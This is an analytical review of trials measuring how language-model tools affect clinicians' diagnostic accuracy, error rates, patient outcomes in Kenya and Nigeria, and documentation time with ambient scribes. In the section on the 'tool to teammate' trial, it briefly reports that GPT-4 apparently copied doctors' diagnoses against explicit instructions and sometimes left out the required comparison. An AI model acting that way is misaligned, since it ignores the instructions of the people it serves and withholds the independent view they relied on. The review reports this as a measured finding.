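In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. Their 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, completed 556 evaluations of ten difficult cases. Doctors in the AI arm first gave their own answer, then saw a suggestion that GPT-5 had written in advance. They could revise their answer, but they couldn't ask the model anything.

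Doctors with GPT-5's suggestion had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of evaluations, compared with 37.2% in the control arm, a difference of 20.3 points. The adjusted odds ratio was 2.8 (1.5 to 5.2). For the single most likely diagnosis, the figures were 51.5% and 33.0%. GPT-5 alone had the right diagnosis in its top three in 77.1% of cases.

The effect may have been ten times that of the first trial partly because GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4, and partly because the cases were harder for the doctors, which left more to gain. But the control group also had no other resources to consult, as Bentegeac and colleagues acknowledge, and a kidney specialist with a puzzling patient would normally look something up. The 20 points therefore overstate what GPT-5 would add to a specialist's usual resources, by an unknown amount.

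The trial also shows why a separate control arm is useful. Before seeing GPT-5's suggestion, doctors in the AI arm were right in only 25.4% of evaluations, compared with 37.2% in the control arm. A before-and-after comparison within the AI arm would therefore have put GPT-5's benefit at 32 percentage points instead of 20. The AI arm's lower initial accuracy may be due to chance, to its doctors' somewhat shorter experience, or to doctors putting less effort into a first answer when they know help is coming.

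Because the researchers recorded both answers, they could count how often doctors took good advice. In 178 evaluations, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. After seeing GPT-5's diagnosis, doctors corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. Only 1 of the 69 answers that began correct became wrong after a wrong suggestion. This may be weak evidence against automation bias, because the 69 seem to include answers where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor and there was no bad advice to follow.

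### Training the doctors

If the first trial found so little benefit because doctors used GPT-4 badly, doctors who know how to use a model should gain more. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with such doctors in Pakistan, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognise when it is wrong, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works. The researchers randomly gave half of them GPT-4o. The control arm could use PubMed, Google without its AI summaries, or any other resource except language models, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah.

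The 58 doctors who finished had 75 minutes for up to six cases and were graded on the same elements as in the first US trial. Those using GPT-4o scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2), and the two groups took about the same time. This is the largest effect in any of these trials, even though the control group could look things up.

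Doctors in both groups received 20 hours of training, and only one group had GPT-4o. The trial therefore can't show how much they would have gained from GPT-4o without the training, though the university's announcement leans toward crediting the training. To test the training itself, researchers would have to randomize who gets it.

A comparison with the first US trial also suggests a different explanation for the large effect in Pakistan. The trained doctors in Pakistan scored 71.4% with a model, and the US doctors, who had no comparable training, scored 76%. Their scores without a model were much further apart, at 42.6% in Pakistan and 74% in the United States. This comparison is loose because the cases and graders may not have been equally demanding, but the effect in Pakistan seems to have been large mainly because the doctors there had much more room to improve. Training may still have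 helped them do so. Another trial, *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, randomized 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands and also found that access to GPT-4o improved their work on written cases.

On average, GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors in Pakistan who used it, but the doctors did better in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the model seems to have missed.

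### Changing the interface

The most direct follow-up to the first trial kept the same cases and scoring but changed how doctors worked with GPT-4. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4 to act like a colleague. It was to analyse the case independently, list its diagnoses alongside the doctor's, point out where they agreed and disagreed, criticise both, and invite discussion. A facilitator showed the doctors how to paste in the whole case, so they didn't have to decide what to type.

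The researchers randomly assigned 70 US doctors to two groups. The model-first group saw GPT-4's analysis before answering. The model-second group answered with ordinary resources, pasted their answer and the case into GPT-4, read the comparison and then revised. The average score was 85% with the model first and 82% with the model second, compared with 75% with ordinary resources alone. The estimated gains over ordinary resources were 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) with the model first and 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) with the model second.

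The 75% is the score of the model-second group's own first answers, not that of a separate control arm. The 6.8 points are therefore a before-and-after difference, and some of it may come from a second look at the case. The 75% could also be too low if these doctors held back at first because they expected help, as may have happened in the nephrology trial. A large distortion is unlikely, though, because the control arm had scored 74% on the same cases a year earlier.

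The published version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), attributes the improvement over the first trial to the new way of working, because GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both. This is a fair argument, but the trials also differed in other ways. Fewer of the doctors were new to AI than a year earlier, and different people graded the answers. The 6.8-point result, like that of the management trial, also falls inside the first trial's confidence interval, so part of the apparent improvement could be chance.

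It is also unclear which part of the design helped. Everett and colleagues cared most about an independent second opinion, but GPT-4 often didn't provide one. In a sample of cases where GPT-4 had already seen the doctor's three diagnoses, its own list contained all three 48% of the time, compared with 3% where it had not seen any. It apparently copied the doctor, against explicit instructions. In 10% of model-second cases, it also left out the comparison. The model-first group, for whom the comparison was optional, did at least as well as the model-second group.

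Barone and colleagues describe an analysis of doctors' chat logs that found no clear advantage for any way of entering a case, whether doctors pasted all of it, copied parts, summarised it or typed short searches. The analysis is weak evidence because the doctors chose their own method, but it doesn't support the idea that the gain came from GPT-4 always receiving the whole case.

Advice from the model sometimes made answers worse. On the four points for the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the scores of doctors in the model-second group rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Nearly all the losses were one point, while more than half of the gains were two points or more.

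### Comparing the effects

| Trial | Task | Training in AI use | Interface | Control resources | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Diagnosis | None | GPT-4 chat | Usual resources | 2 (−4 to 8) |
| GPT-4 management trial | Management | Basic | GPT-4 chat | Usual resources | 6.5 (2.7 to 10.2) |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Diagnosis of kidney disease | None described | Fixed suggestion from GPT-5 after the doctor's answer | None | 20.3 (odds ratio 2.8, 1.5 to 5.2) |
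| Pakistan trial | Diagnosis | 20 hours in both arms | GPT-4o chat | Usual resources | 27.5 (22.8 to 32.2) |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | Diagnosis | Short demonstration | Customised GPT-4, before the doctor's answer | Usual resources (first answers of the other group) | 9.9 (4.7 to 15) |
| Everett and colleagues, model second | Diagnosis | Short demonstration | Customised GPT-4, after the doctor's answer | Usual resources (the same doctors' first answers) | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |

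The four effects measured in US doctors with their usual resources are between 2 and 10 points. The two large effects were measured against control arms in which doctors earned less than half the marks, one with no resources and one that scored 42.6%. Doctors without a model also earned less than half the marks in the management trial, but so did GPT-4 alone, so it could add little to what the doctors knew. A large effect seems to require both that doctors score poorly without the model and that the model scores well alone.

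Across the trials, doctors who used a model gained very different shares of its lead over unassisted doctors. In the first trial, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the control arm, and doctors who used it gained 2 of those points, or an eighth. Doctors gained 20 of 40 points in the nephrology trial, 27.5 of 39 in the Pakistan trial, and 6.5 of 7.3, or nearly nine-tenths, in the management trial. These shares are imprecise, especially in the two US trials, but they vary too widely for a model's lead to be much use in predicting how much doctors will gain from it.

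### MAI-DxO against doctors

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported an even bigger lead over doctors. The system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that debate the diagnosis like a panel of doctors as information comes in. Both MAI-DxO and the physicians started with incomplete cases and had to ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical cases from emergency departments, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

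This tests clinical skill better than an exam question does, because finding the relevant information is part of the task. It also includes common problems, so the result isn't limited to unusual cases. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) that much of the system's progress came from better underlying models, that Microsoft's panel added to it, and that the system did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

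The size of the lead depends heavily on which doctors are tested and what they can consult. According to a Korean news report, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박정민, 2026), physicians without reference materials scored only 22% on the 304 journal cases. Those with textbooks and web searches scored 14 points higher, a difference larger than most of the effects in the table. This gap also suggests how much the nephrology trial's result may have benefited from a control arm that had neither. Microsoft also tested no specialists, although a hospital would normally send patients this difficult to a specialist or a team of them. Generalists are a more realistic comparison for the emergency cases.

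Microsoft's comparison did not include doctors using MAI-DxO. MAI-DxO's lead on the hard cases is 47 points. If doctors using it gained an eighth of that, as in the first GPT-4 trial, they would improve by about 6 points. If they gained nine-tenths, as in the management trial, they would improve by about 42. The published figures don't show which estimate is closer. The gain may depend, for example, on whether doctors see only the final diagnosis or can also follow the questions and tests that led to it. Microsoft has begun a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, according to 박정민.

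### What a simulated case leaves out

Like exam questions, written cases begin after someone else has gathered the information. Everett and colleagues list history-taking, examination and the choice of tests as core parts of diagnosis that their trial did not assess. MAI-DxO's cases require some of this work, but the system still has no patient to examine. Bentegeac and colleagues note that their cases supply selected information around a single diagnosis, whereas real records are fragmented and noisy. A doctor who overlooks a swollen leg will not mention it to the model either, which will make the model's advice worse.

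Researchers also choose cases difficult enough to separate good answers from bad ones, but most cases a general doctor sees are easier. Suppose a model adds 10 points on hard cases and makes no difference on the rest. If one patient in ten is a hard case, the average effect across all patients is 1 point. The same dilution will affect any result from cases chosen for their difficulty.

The doctors in these trials were also unusually well placed to use a model. They had volunteered, and 91% of those in Everett and colleagues' trial were open to AI help with complex reasoning beforehand. They had the model open, a coordinator nearby and around ten minutes for each case, with no patient waiting outside. In a clinic, a doctor must notice that a case is difficult enough to ask about and find the time to type it in.

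Some of what simulated cases leave out may make the model look less useful than it is. A busy doctor may have no time to consult UpToDate or PubMed, so a quick answer from a model could help more in a clinic than in a trial where the control group has time to search. The model may also prompt a doctor to ask the patient another question, which isn't possible with a written case.

Finally, the doctors' decisions in these trials did not affect real patients. A good plan earns points even if a real patient could not afford the drug or would not return for the scan, and in the management trial a dangerous suggestion did not lower the score. A higher score on simulated cases is evidence that doctors would reason better about written cases, but trials with real patients are needed to show whether their patients would do better.

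## Measuring the effect of decision support in working clinics

Some of the most detailed evidence on a language model in everyday care comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In February 2024 Penda gave its clinical officers AI Consult, a tool that sends the notes of a visit to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displays the model's comments, but the clinical officers still make every decision. Researchers have reviewed the tool's safety, compared error rates with and without it, and run a randomized trial that followed patients for two weeks.

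### Harmful advice from the first version

In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and they did so in 47% of visits between July and September 2024. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits, comparing the clinician's first notes, GPT-4o's advice and the final notes for each one.

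The reviewers judged 99% of the advice consistent with local guidelines. They found invented or inaccurate content in 3.4% of visits. In one case GPT-4o read "FGC", shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". In 115 visits, or 7.8% (95% confidence interval 6.5% to 9.3%), they found advice that could have harmed the patient, most often an unsuitable drug. The final notes reflected this advice fully in 25 of these visits and partly in another 42.

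The reviewers saw a safety problem in the clinician's first notes in 547 visits. GPT-4o's advice helped to remove or reduce the problem in 118 of these visits (22%). Agweyu and colleagues compare this with the 58% of harmful recommendations that reached the final notes, and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on good advice.

That conclusion is probably too strong. The researchers later audited the cases that reviewers had marked as major safety concerns. Many were judgement calls, and in most of them GPT-4o had missed or endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then changed nothing could appear to have followed harmful advice, whereas following good advice usually meant making a change. In 62% of visits, clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice. Much of the gap between 58% and 22% could therefore come from clinicians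 leaving their notes unchanged rather than from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong.

Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the 115 recommendations. But the reviews had no control group, so they can't show whether patients were safer with or without the tool.

### Fewer errors in the records

Penda redesigned AI Consult in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. GPT-4o now checks the notes whenever a clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions. A green tick means it found no problem, and a yellow bell means it has a suggestion the clinician can open. For a serious problem, such as missing vital signs, a red alert pops up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

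*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied the new version of the tool over about 40,000 visits in 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. This random assignment makes the study much stronger evidence than observational research, with which it is sometimes grouped because it used routine records. OpenAI paid for the study, and staff from OpenAI and Penda wrote it together.

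OpenAI also selected 108 physicians, who rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, March and April 2025, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) with the tool, or about 6 fewer diagnostic and 7 fewer treatment errors per 100 visits. They also found 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in choosing tests.

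These reductions come from the tool combined with a campaign to get clinicians to use it. In February, the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians were ignoring many alerts, and at the start 35% to 40% of their visits ended with a red alert unresolved. The rate was about the same in the control group, where GPT-4o checked the notes but clinicians didn't see the alerts. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians individually and told them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

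The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference instead of creating a false one, so it doesn't explain the result.

A more serious problem is that the raters saw only what the clinicians had written. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where a rater can't tell whether the clinician never asked a question or just didn't write down the answer. The improvements in diagnosis and treatment are more convincing, because a prescription in the record is usually the one the patient gets. But a fuller note can still make the same prescription look better justified.

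Korom and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the visits, and its ratings showed a larger drop in treatment errors, 22%. They suggest that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people work to improve it. The clinicians had been revising their notes until a similar model no longer flagged problems.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% whose clinician had the tool said they were no better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and only 39% of patients answered. Patients' responses may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drug they wanted.

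One patient died in each group, and both deaths show how the tool might help. In the control group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after GPT-4o had raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see. In the intervention group, an infant with low oxygen died although GPT-4o had recommended giving oxygen. The infant died in the first weeks, when red alerts did not display reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

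### A randomized trial with patient outcomes

A trial designed to test whether patients did better with AI Consult began four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who didn't know which clinicians had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians judged each reported event.

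Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), which gives an unadjusted odds ratio of 1.08. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, so the adjusted result points towards a benefit, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

#### How adjustment reversed the direction

The trial randomized clinicians, each of whom saw many patients at particular clinics, and by chance the two arms had very different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool's arm and 8.6% in the control arm, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% in the tool's arm and 13% in the control arm. If patients at some clinics are sicker or more likely to come back, the arm with more of those patients will have more failures even if the tool has no effect.

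An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| Clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 12 of 300 (4.0%) | 18 of 600 (3.0%) |
| Healthier patients | 7 of 700 (1.0%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both together | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) |

The tool lowers the failure rate by a quarter in each clinic. The combined rate is still higher with the tool because 600 of the 1,000 patients in the tool arm come from the clinic where failure is common, compared with 300 of 1,000 in the control arm. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients only with others from the same clinic gives an odds ratio of about 0.75, which is a better estimate of the tool's effect.

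The trial's statistical model made a similar comparison across all 16 clinics. It also gave each clinician a separate baseline risk, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. For instance, a clinician who rarely refers patients to hospital will affect the outcomes of everyone they see. Ninety patients of one clinician therefore provide less information about the tool than ninety patients who each saw a different clinician. Accounting for this clustering usually widens the confidence interval. It can also change the estimate, because a few busy clinicians with unusual patients then have less influence on it.

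The result changed direction after adjustment, which is reason for some suspicion, but adjusting for clinic and clinician is standard in a trial of this kind. Further adjustment for patients' age, sex and diagnosis, the time of the visit and the clinician's experience gave a similar odds ratio, 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics also favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than separate estimates would provide, because the model estimated the clinics together and pulled each clinic's result towards the average.

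NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. The 23% is a reduction in the adjusted odds of failure, but the trial did not observe fewer failures with the tool.

#### Better notes and unheeded alerts

The trial's panel of six Kenyan family physicians also rated the records of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes and 1.71 times for the treatment plan. All three differences were highly statistically significant.

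These ratings have the same weakness as those in the earlier study, and the trial's software may have made it worse. Clinicians could copy parts of GPT-4o's suggestions into their notes, so the panel may have been partly rating GPT-4o's writing.

The researchers also counted some specific decisions, which showed no clear improvement. The odds ratio was 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) for correct use of antibiotics and 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) for new diagnoses of high blood pressure in adults. The intervals are wide, especially for antibiotics, so the tool could have improved these decisions or made them worse. Antibiotic spending was 15 cents per patient lower with the tool, which is more than the 4 cents per patient that GPT-4o cost. The saving is encouraging, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

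The panel then reviewed 1,000 red alerts to see whether they gave clinicians good advice. It rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in 28.4% of cases.

Some of the other responses may have been more reasonable than they looked. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026) point out in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* that clinicians may reject advice because of a patient's preferences or information that the model lacks. The panel couldn't consider these reasons unless the clinician recorded them. But unrecorded reasons seem unlikely to explain most of the 716 responses that the panel judged unjustified, so clinicians probably failed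 to act on a good deal of useful advice.

### How much benefit the trial leaves possible

Supporters of the tool can argue that the trial was too small. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which would be a large effect for software that comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, a co-author at PATH, the nonprofit that sponsored the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

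The trial doesn't contradict the better ratings of records. Its estimate is 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. If treatment failures had fallen by 13%, as treatment errors did in the study by Korom and colleagues, the odds ratio would have been about 0.87, well inside the trial's interval.

A small effect could still be worth having. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so if the estimate of 5 fewer failures per 1,000 visits were right, the tool would prevent about 2,000 failures a year. The model fees would be about $16,000, though Penda would also have to pay for software and training.

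The trial may also have underestimated what the tool can do. It added no incentives for clinicians to use the tool, although the earlier study had found a larger effect once Penda started its campaign. Many clinicians in the control arm had probably used the first version of AI Consult and may have learned from it. In the earlier study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed about the same among the others. This suggests clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes.

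Two weeks of follow-up may also be too short to reveal a missed diagnosis. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted Njeri to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If Njeri had treated him for a cold and sent him home, he might have had no further trouble for 14 days, and a trial like this one would have counted the visit as a success.

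The interval includes a useful benefit, but also no benefit and a slight harm, so these results don't show that the tool reduces treatment failure. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went to hospital. The panel linked none of these events to the tool, but the numbers are too small to rule out a rare harm.

The low failure rate also shows that errors in the records are only loosely linked to patients' outcomes. Judging from Korom and colleagues' figures, raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool. In the trial, at largely the same clinics, only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure. Most primary care patients recover from minor illnesses even if their treatment is imperfect, so a tool could prevent many such errors with little effect on 14-day outcomes.

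### Checking the notes against the patients in Nigeria

The reviewers in Kenya had never met the patients whose records they rated. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem by studying 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The 21 participating health workers had three-year diplomas and normally worked under the supervision of a nurse or physician.

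At each visit, a health worker examined the patient and wrote a note with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. A language model commented on the note, and the health worker wrote a second version, adopting whatever advice seemed right. A physician then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Afterwards, the physician read the health worker's two notes in random order, without being told which was which, and judged what would have gone wrong if the clinic had followed each plan. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

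The model's effect is the average difference between the second note and the first. Both notes concern the same patient and come from the same health worker, so an unequal mix of clinics can't distort the comparison as it did in Kenya. Health workers may have put less effort into the first note because they knew feedback was coming, as may have happened in the kidney trial by Bentegeac and colleagues. But this would make the model look more helpful than it was, so it can't explain why the study found little benefit.

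#### What physicians and laboratory tests found

In response to the model's feedback, the health workers changed prescriptions in 54% of visits, diagnoses in 41% and tests in 33%. After 95% of visits, they reported that the model had helped them provide better care.

The physicians who had examined the patients mostly disagreed. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the model's help lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2. These ratings cover 450 patients because a software fault prevented the random ordering of notes in the first weeks. The share of plans that left out a needed drug fell from 38.3% to 35.8%, while tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

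The laboratory results were also mixed. After seeing the model's advice, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which is useful in a dry season when few patients have malaria. They also dropped one that would have been positive, because a health worker misapplied the advice. They added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and only one of each was positive. Treatment for the three conditions was wrong in 7.4% of cases before the advice and 7.0% after it, a difference that could be due to chance.

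#### Reviewers who had only the records

Abaluck and colleagues also had three academic physicians from Kano review the notes of 59 patients. They could compare these ratings with those of the physicians who had examined the same 59 people. The intervals are approximate:

| Effect of the model's help | Academic physicians | Physicians who examined the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with an error | −16 points (−24 to −7) | −4 points (−13 to 6) |
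| Plans judged less harmful than the other version | +25 points (12 to 38) | −7 points (−30 to 16) |

People who read the records therefore saw a clear improvement, but people who had met the patients did not. The evidence for this difference is limited, because the sample included only 59 patients and the intervals for the two groups overlap. The researchers also chose these patients because the examining physicians had rated the first plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently, so the sample isn't typical.

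We also can't be sure that the physicians who examined the patients were right. Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model led health workers to change their plans for these patients, and the academic physicians expected more benefit from the extra care than the examining physicians did. The academics had more training and may have judged the long-term risks better, but the examining physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep taking the drugs.

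The laboratory results are another reason not to treat the examining physicians' plans as a perfect standard. About 11% of the patients in the anaemia analysis had anaemia, and the examining physicians and the health workers both failed to order a test for nearly all of them. The lack of extra positive results is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit than the physicians' ratings are, although it covers only three conditions.

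#### Following good and bad advice alike

The model made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify whether each would bring the health worker's plan closer to the examining physician's. By this measure, 53% would bring the plan closer, 35% would move it further away, and the rest had no clear direction.

Health workers followed 34% of all recommendations. According to the study's counts, they followed 37% of those that would bring their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would move it further away. They had been trained to expect flawed advice and to adopt only what they agreed with, but they could barely tell good recommendations from bad, so their review gave little protection against the model's mistakes.

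Poor notes were part of the problem. When the researchers replaced the health worker's description of the patient with the physician's, the model gave better advice about tests. It still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's. Either the physician's description was also incomplete, or the same facts led the model and the physician to different plans.

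The study could not measure patient outcomes, because nobody carried out the health workers' plans. The cases were also harder than the ones these health workers usually treat. In 77% of visits, the health worker would normally have referred the patient to a physician. The model might do better with simpler cases, although there would be fewer errors to correct.

### When a better record means better care

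Both tools read a clinician's note and flag what seems to be missing or wrong. A reviewer who later rates the note looks for many of the same things. The rating can rise because the clinician examined the patient more carefully and chose a better treatment, or because the clinician wrote more about the same care.

A clinician might examine a child with an infected ear, prescribe an antibiotic and tell the parents to come back if the child is no better in two days, but write only "ear infection" and the name of the drug in the note. After an alert, the clinician might add the temperature, the appearance of the eardrum and the advice to the parents. A reviewer would then see a more complete history and a better plan, although the child had received the same care. The fuller note may help the next clinician who sees the child, but the rating seems to measure the quality of care at this visit.

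Reviewers can also miss errors that leave no trace in the record. If nobody checks a child's neck for swelling, the note won't mention the swelling, with or without the tool, and a wrong diagnosis can look consistent with everything recorded. Abaluck and colleagues give this as a reason for using physicians who examined the same patients.

It therefore helps to ask whether extra writing alone could have improved a reported outcome. Extra writing could easily improve a rating of history-taking, and to some extent a rating of the diagnosis or plan, but it can't change which drug the pharmacy dispensed, whether a laboratory test was positive or whether the patient went to hospital. These direct measures are harder to collect and often too rare or too narrow to show whether care improved, as in both the Kenyan trial and the Nigerian study. But if ratings of records improve and the direct measures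 don't, the ratings are not enough to conclude that patients received better care.

Research on other kinds of AI has relied on similar measures. Jain and colleagues looked for studies of AI decision support in real primary care published up to the end of 2025, before the results of the Kenyan trial. They found ten, mostly of systems built for a single condition. Some systems improved detection. In one trial, software that analysed heart recordings raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. Finding more cases doesn't show that those patients lived longer or felt better, and the reviewers considered it only indirect evidence of benefit.

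Only two of the ten studies measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither found a benefit. In one, 12% of children with asthma had an attack when their clinician used the system, compared with 15% under usual care, but the study's 184 children were too few to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. The other tested a system for physiotherapists treating muscle and joint pain. On one measure of daily functioning, 59.7% of patients improved with the system and 70.3% without it, a difference smaller than the researchers had defined as clinically important. The physiotherapists made little use of the system, mainly to reinforce what they already did.

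## Measuring tools that write notes and letters

The decision support in the Kenyan trial improved notes as a side effect. Other tools write the notes for clinicians, mainly to save them time. The value of these tools depends little on medical knowledge, so they show how much a model can help in ways that an exam doesn't measure.

An ambient scribe is an app that records the conversation between a clinician and a patient, then drafts a note about the visit for the clinician to edit and add to the patient's record. Dictation software only types what a clinician says to it. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out that a scribe also interprets the conversation, so it can leave out a detail, attribute a statement to the wrong person or invent something.

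Some tools work from text, drafting a discharge summary or referral letter from the patient's record, or a reply to a patient's message. A clinician who has just finished a visit can check a scribe's note largely from memory, but may have to go back through the record to check a letter about a long hospital stay.

### Time saved and time spent checking

The time that any of these tools saves is a difference:

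time saved = drafting time avoided − time spent checking and correcting

Suppose a doctor could write a referral letter in 3 minutes. A model drafts it instantly and gets every fact right. The doctor spends 1 minute reading the draft, 1.5 minutes checking the drugs and dates against the record, and half a minute cutting a paragraph the specialist doesn't need. This takes 3 minutes in total, so the draft saves no time. If the letter would have taken 10 minutes to write, the same draft and checks would have saved 7 minutes.

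A more accurate model's drafts would need fewer corrections, but doctors would still have to check them all because they don't know in advance which are right. Doctors can save more time by checking less, but they may leave errors in the record. A study that measures only time can't distinguish time saved this way from a real improvement.

Less time on notes also doesn't guarantee a shorter visit. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observers timed consultations before and after doctors started using a scribe. Documentation took 42.7 seconds less per consultation, but the consultations were no shorter. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports a much larger reduction in documentation time, 69.1%, in simulated visits, but the visits were not significantly shorter.

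### Randomized trials of ambient scribes

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial in which Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA Health randomly assigned 238 physicians to use one of two commercial scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to write notes as usual. After two months, the average time per note had fallen from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds with Nabla, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. It had also fallen in the control group, from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds. Without the control group, Nabla would have appeared to save 41 seconds per note rather than 23.

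The adjusted reduction was 9.5% with Nabla (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). With DAX it was 1.7%, and the interval ran from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase. Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits. If the 23 seconds saved with Nabla came entirely from those visits, it saved nearly 80 seconds on each note it drafted. Using it for every visit might save less per note, though, because physicians may have chosen the visits where it helped most.

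Clinicians used the scribe more in a trial at the University of Wisconsin. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), 66 clinicians received a scribe called Abridge in three waves, in random order, and those still waiting served as the control group. The clinicians used Abridge for a median of 71% of their notes, and it reduced their time on notes by about 20 minutes per 8-hour day (15 to 26).

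Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, had 160 volunteers use two scribes in random order. One product saved about 3 minutes more per day than the other. Nobody was randomly assigned to work without a scribe, so the trial is better evidence for choosing between the two products than for deciding whether to buy a scribe at all.

#### After-hours work

Many clinicians finish their notes in the evening. Hospitals hope that scribes will reduce this work, but the evidence that they do is weak. In Wisconsin, after-hours work fell by about 11 minutes a day once the researchers excluded extreme values, but the interval ranged from a 23-minute reduction to no change. Chowdhury and colleagues found that after-hours work was largely unaffected.

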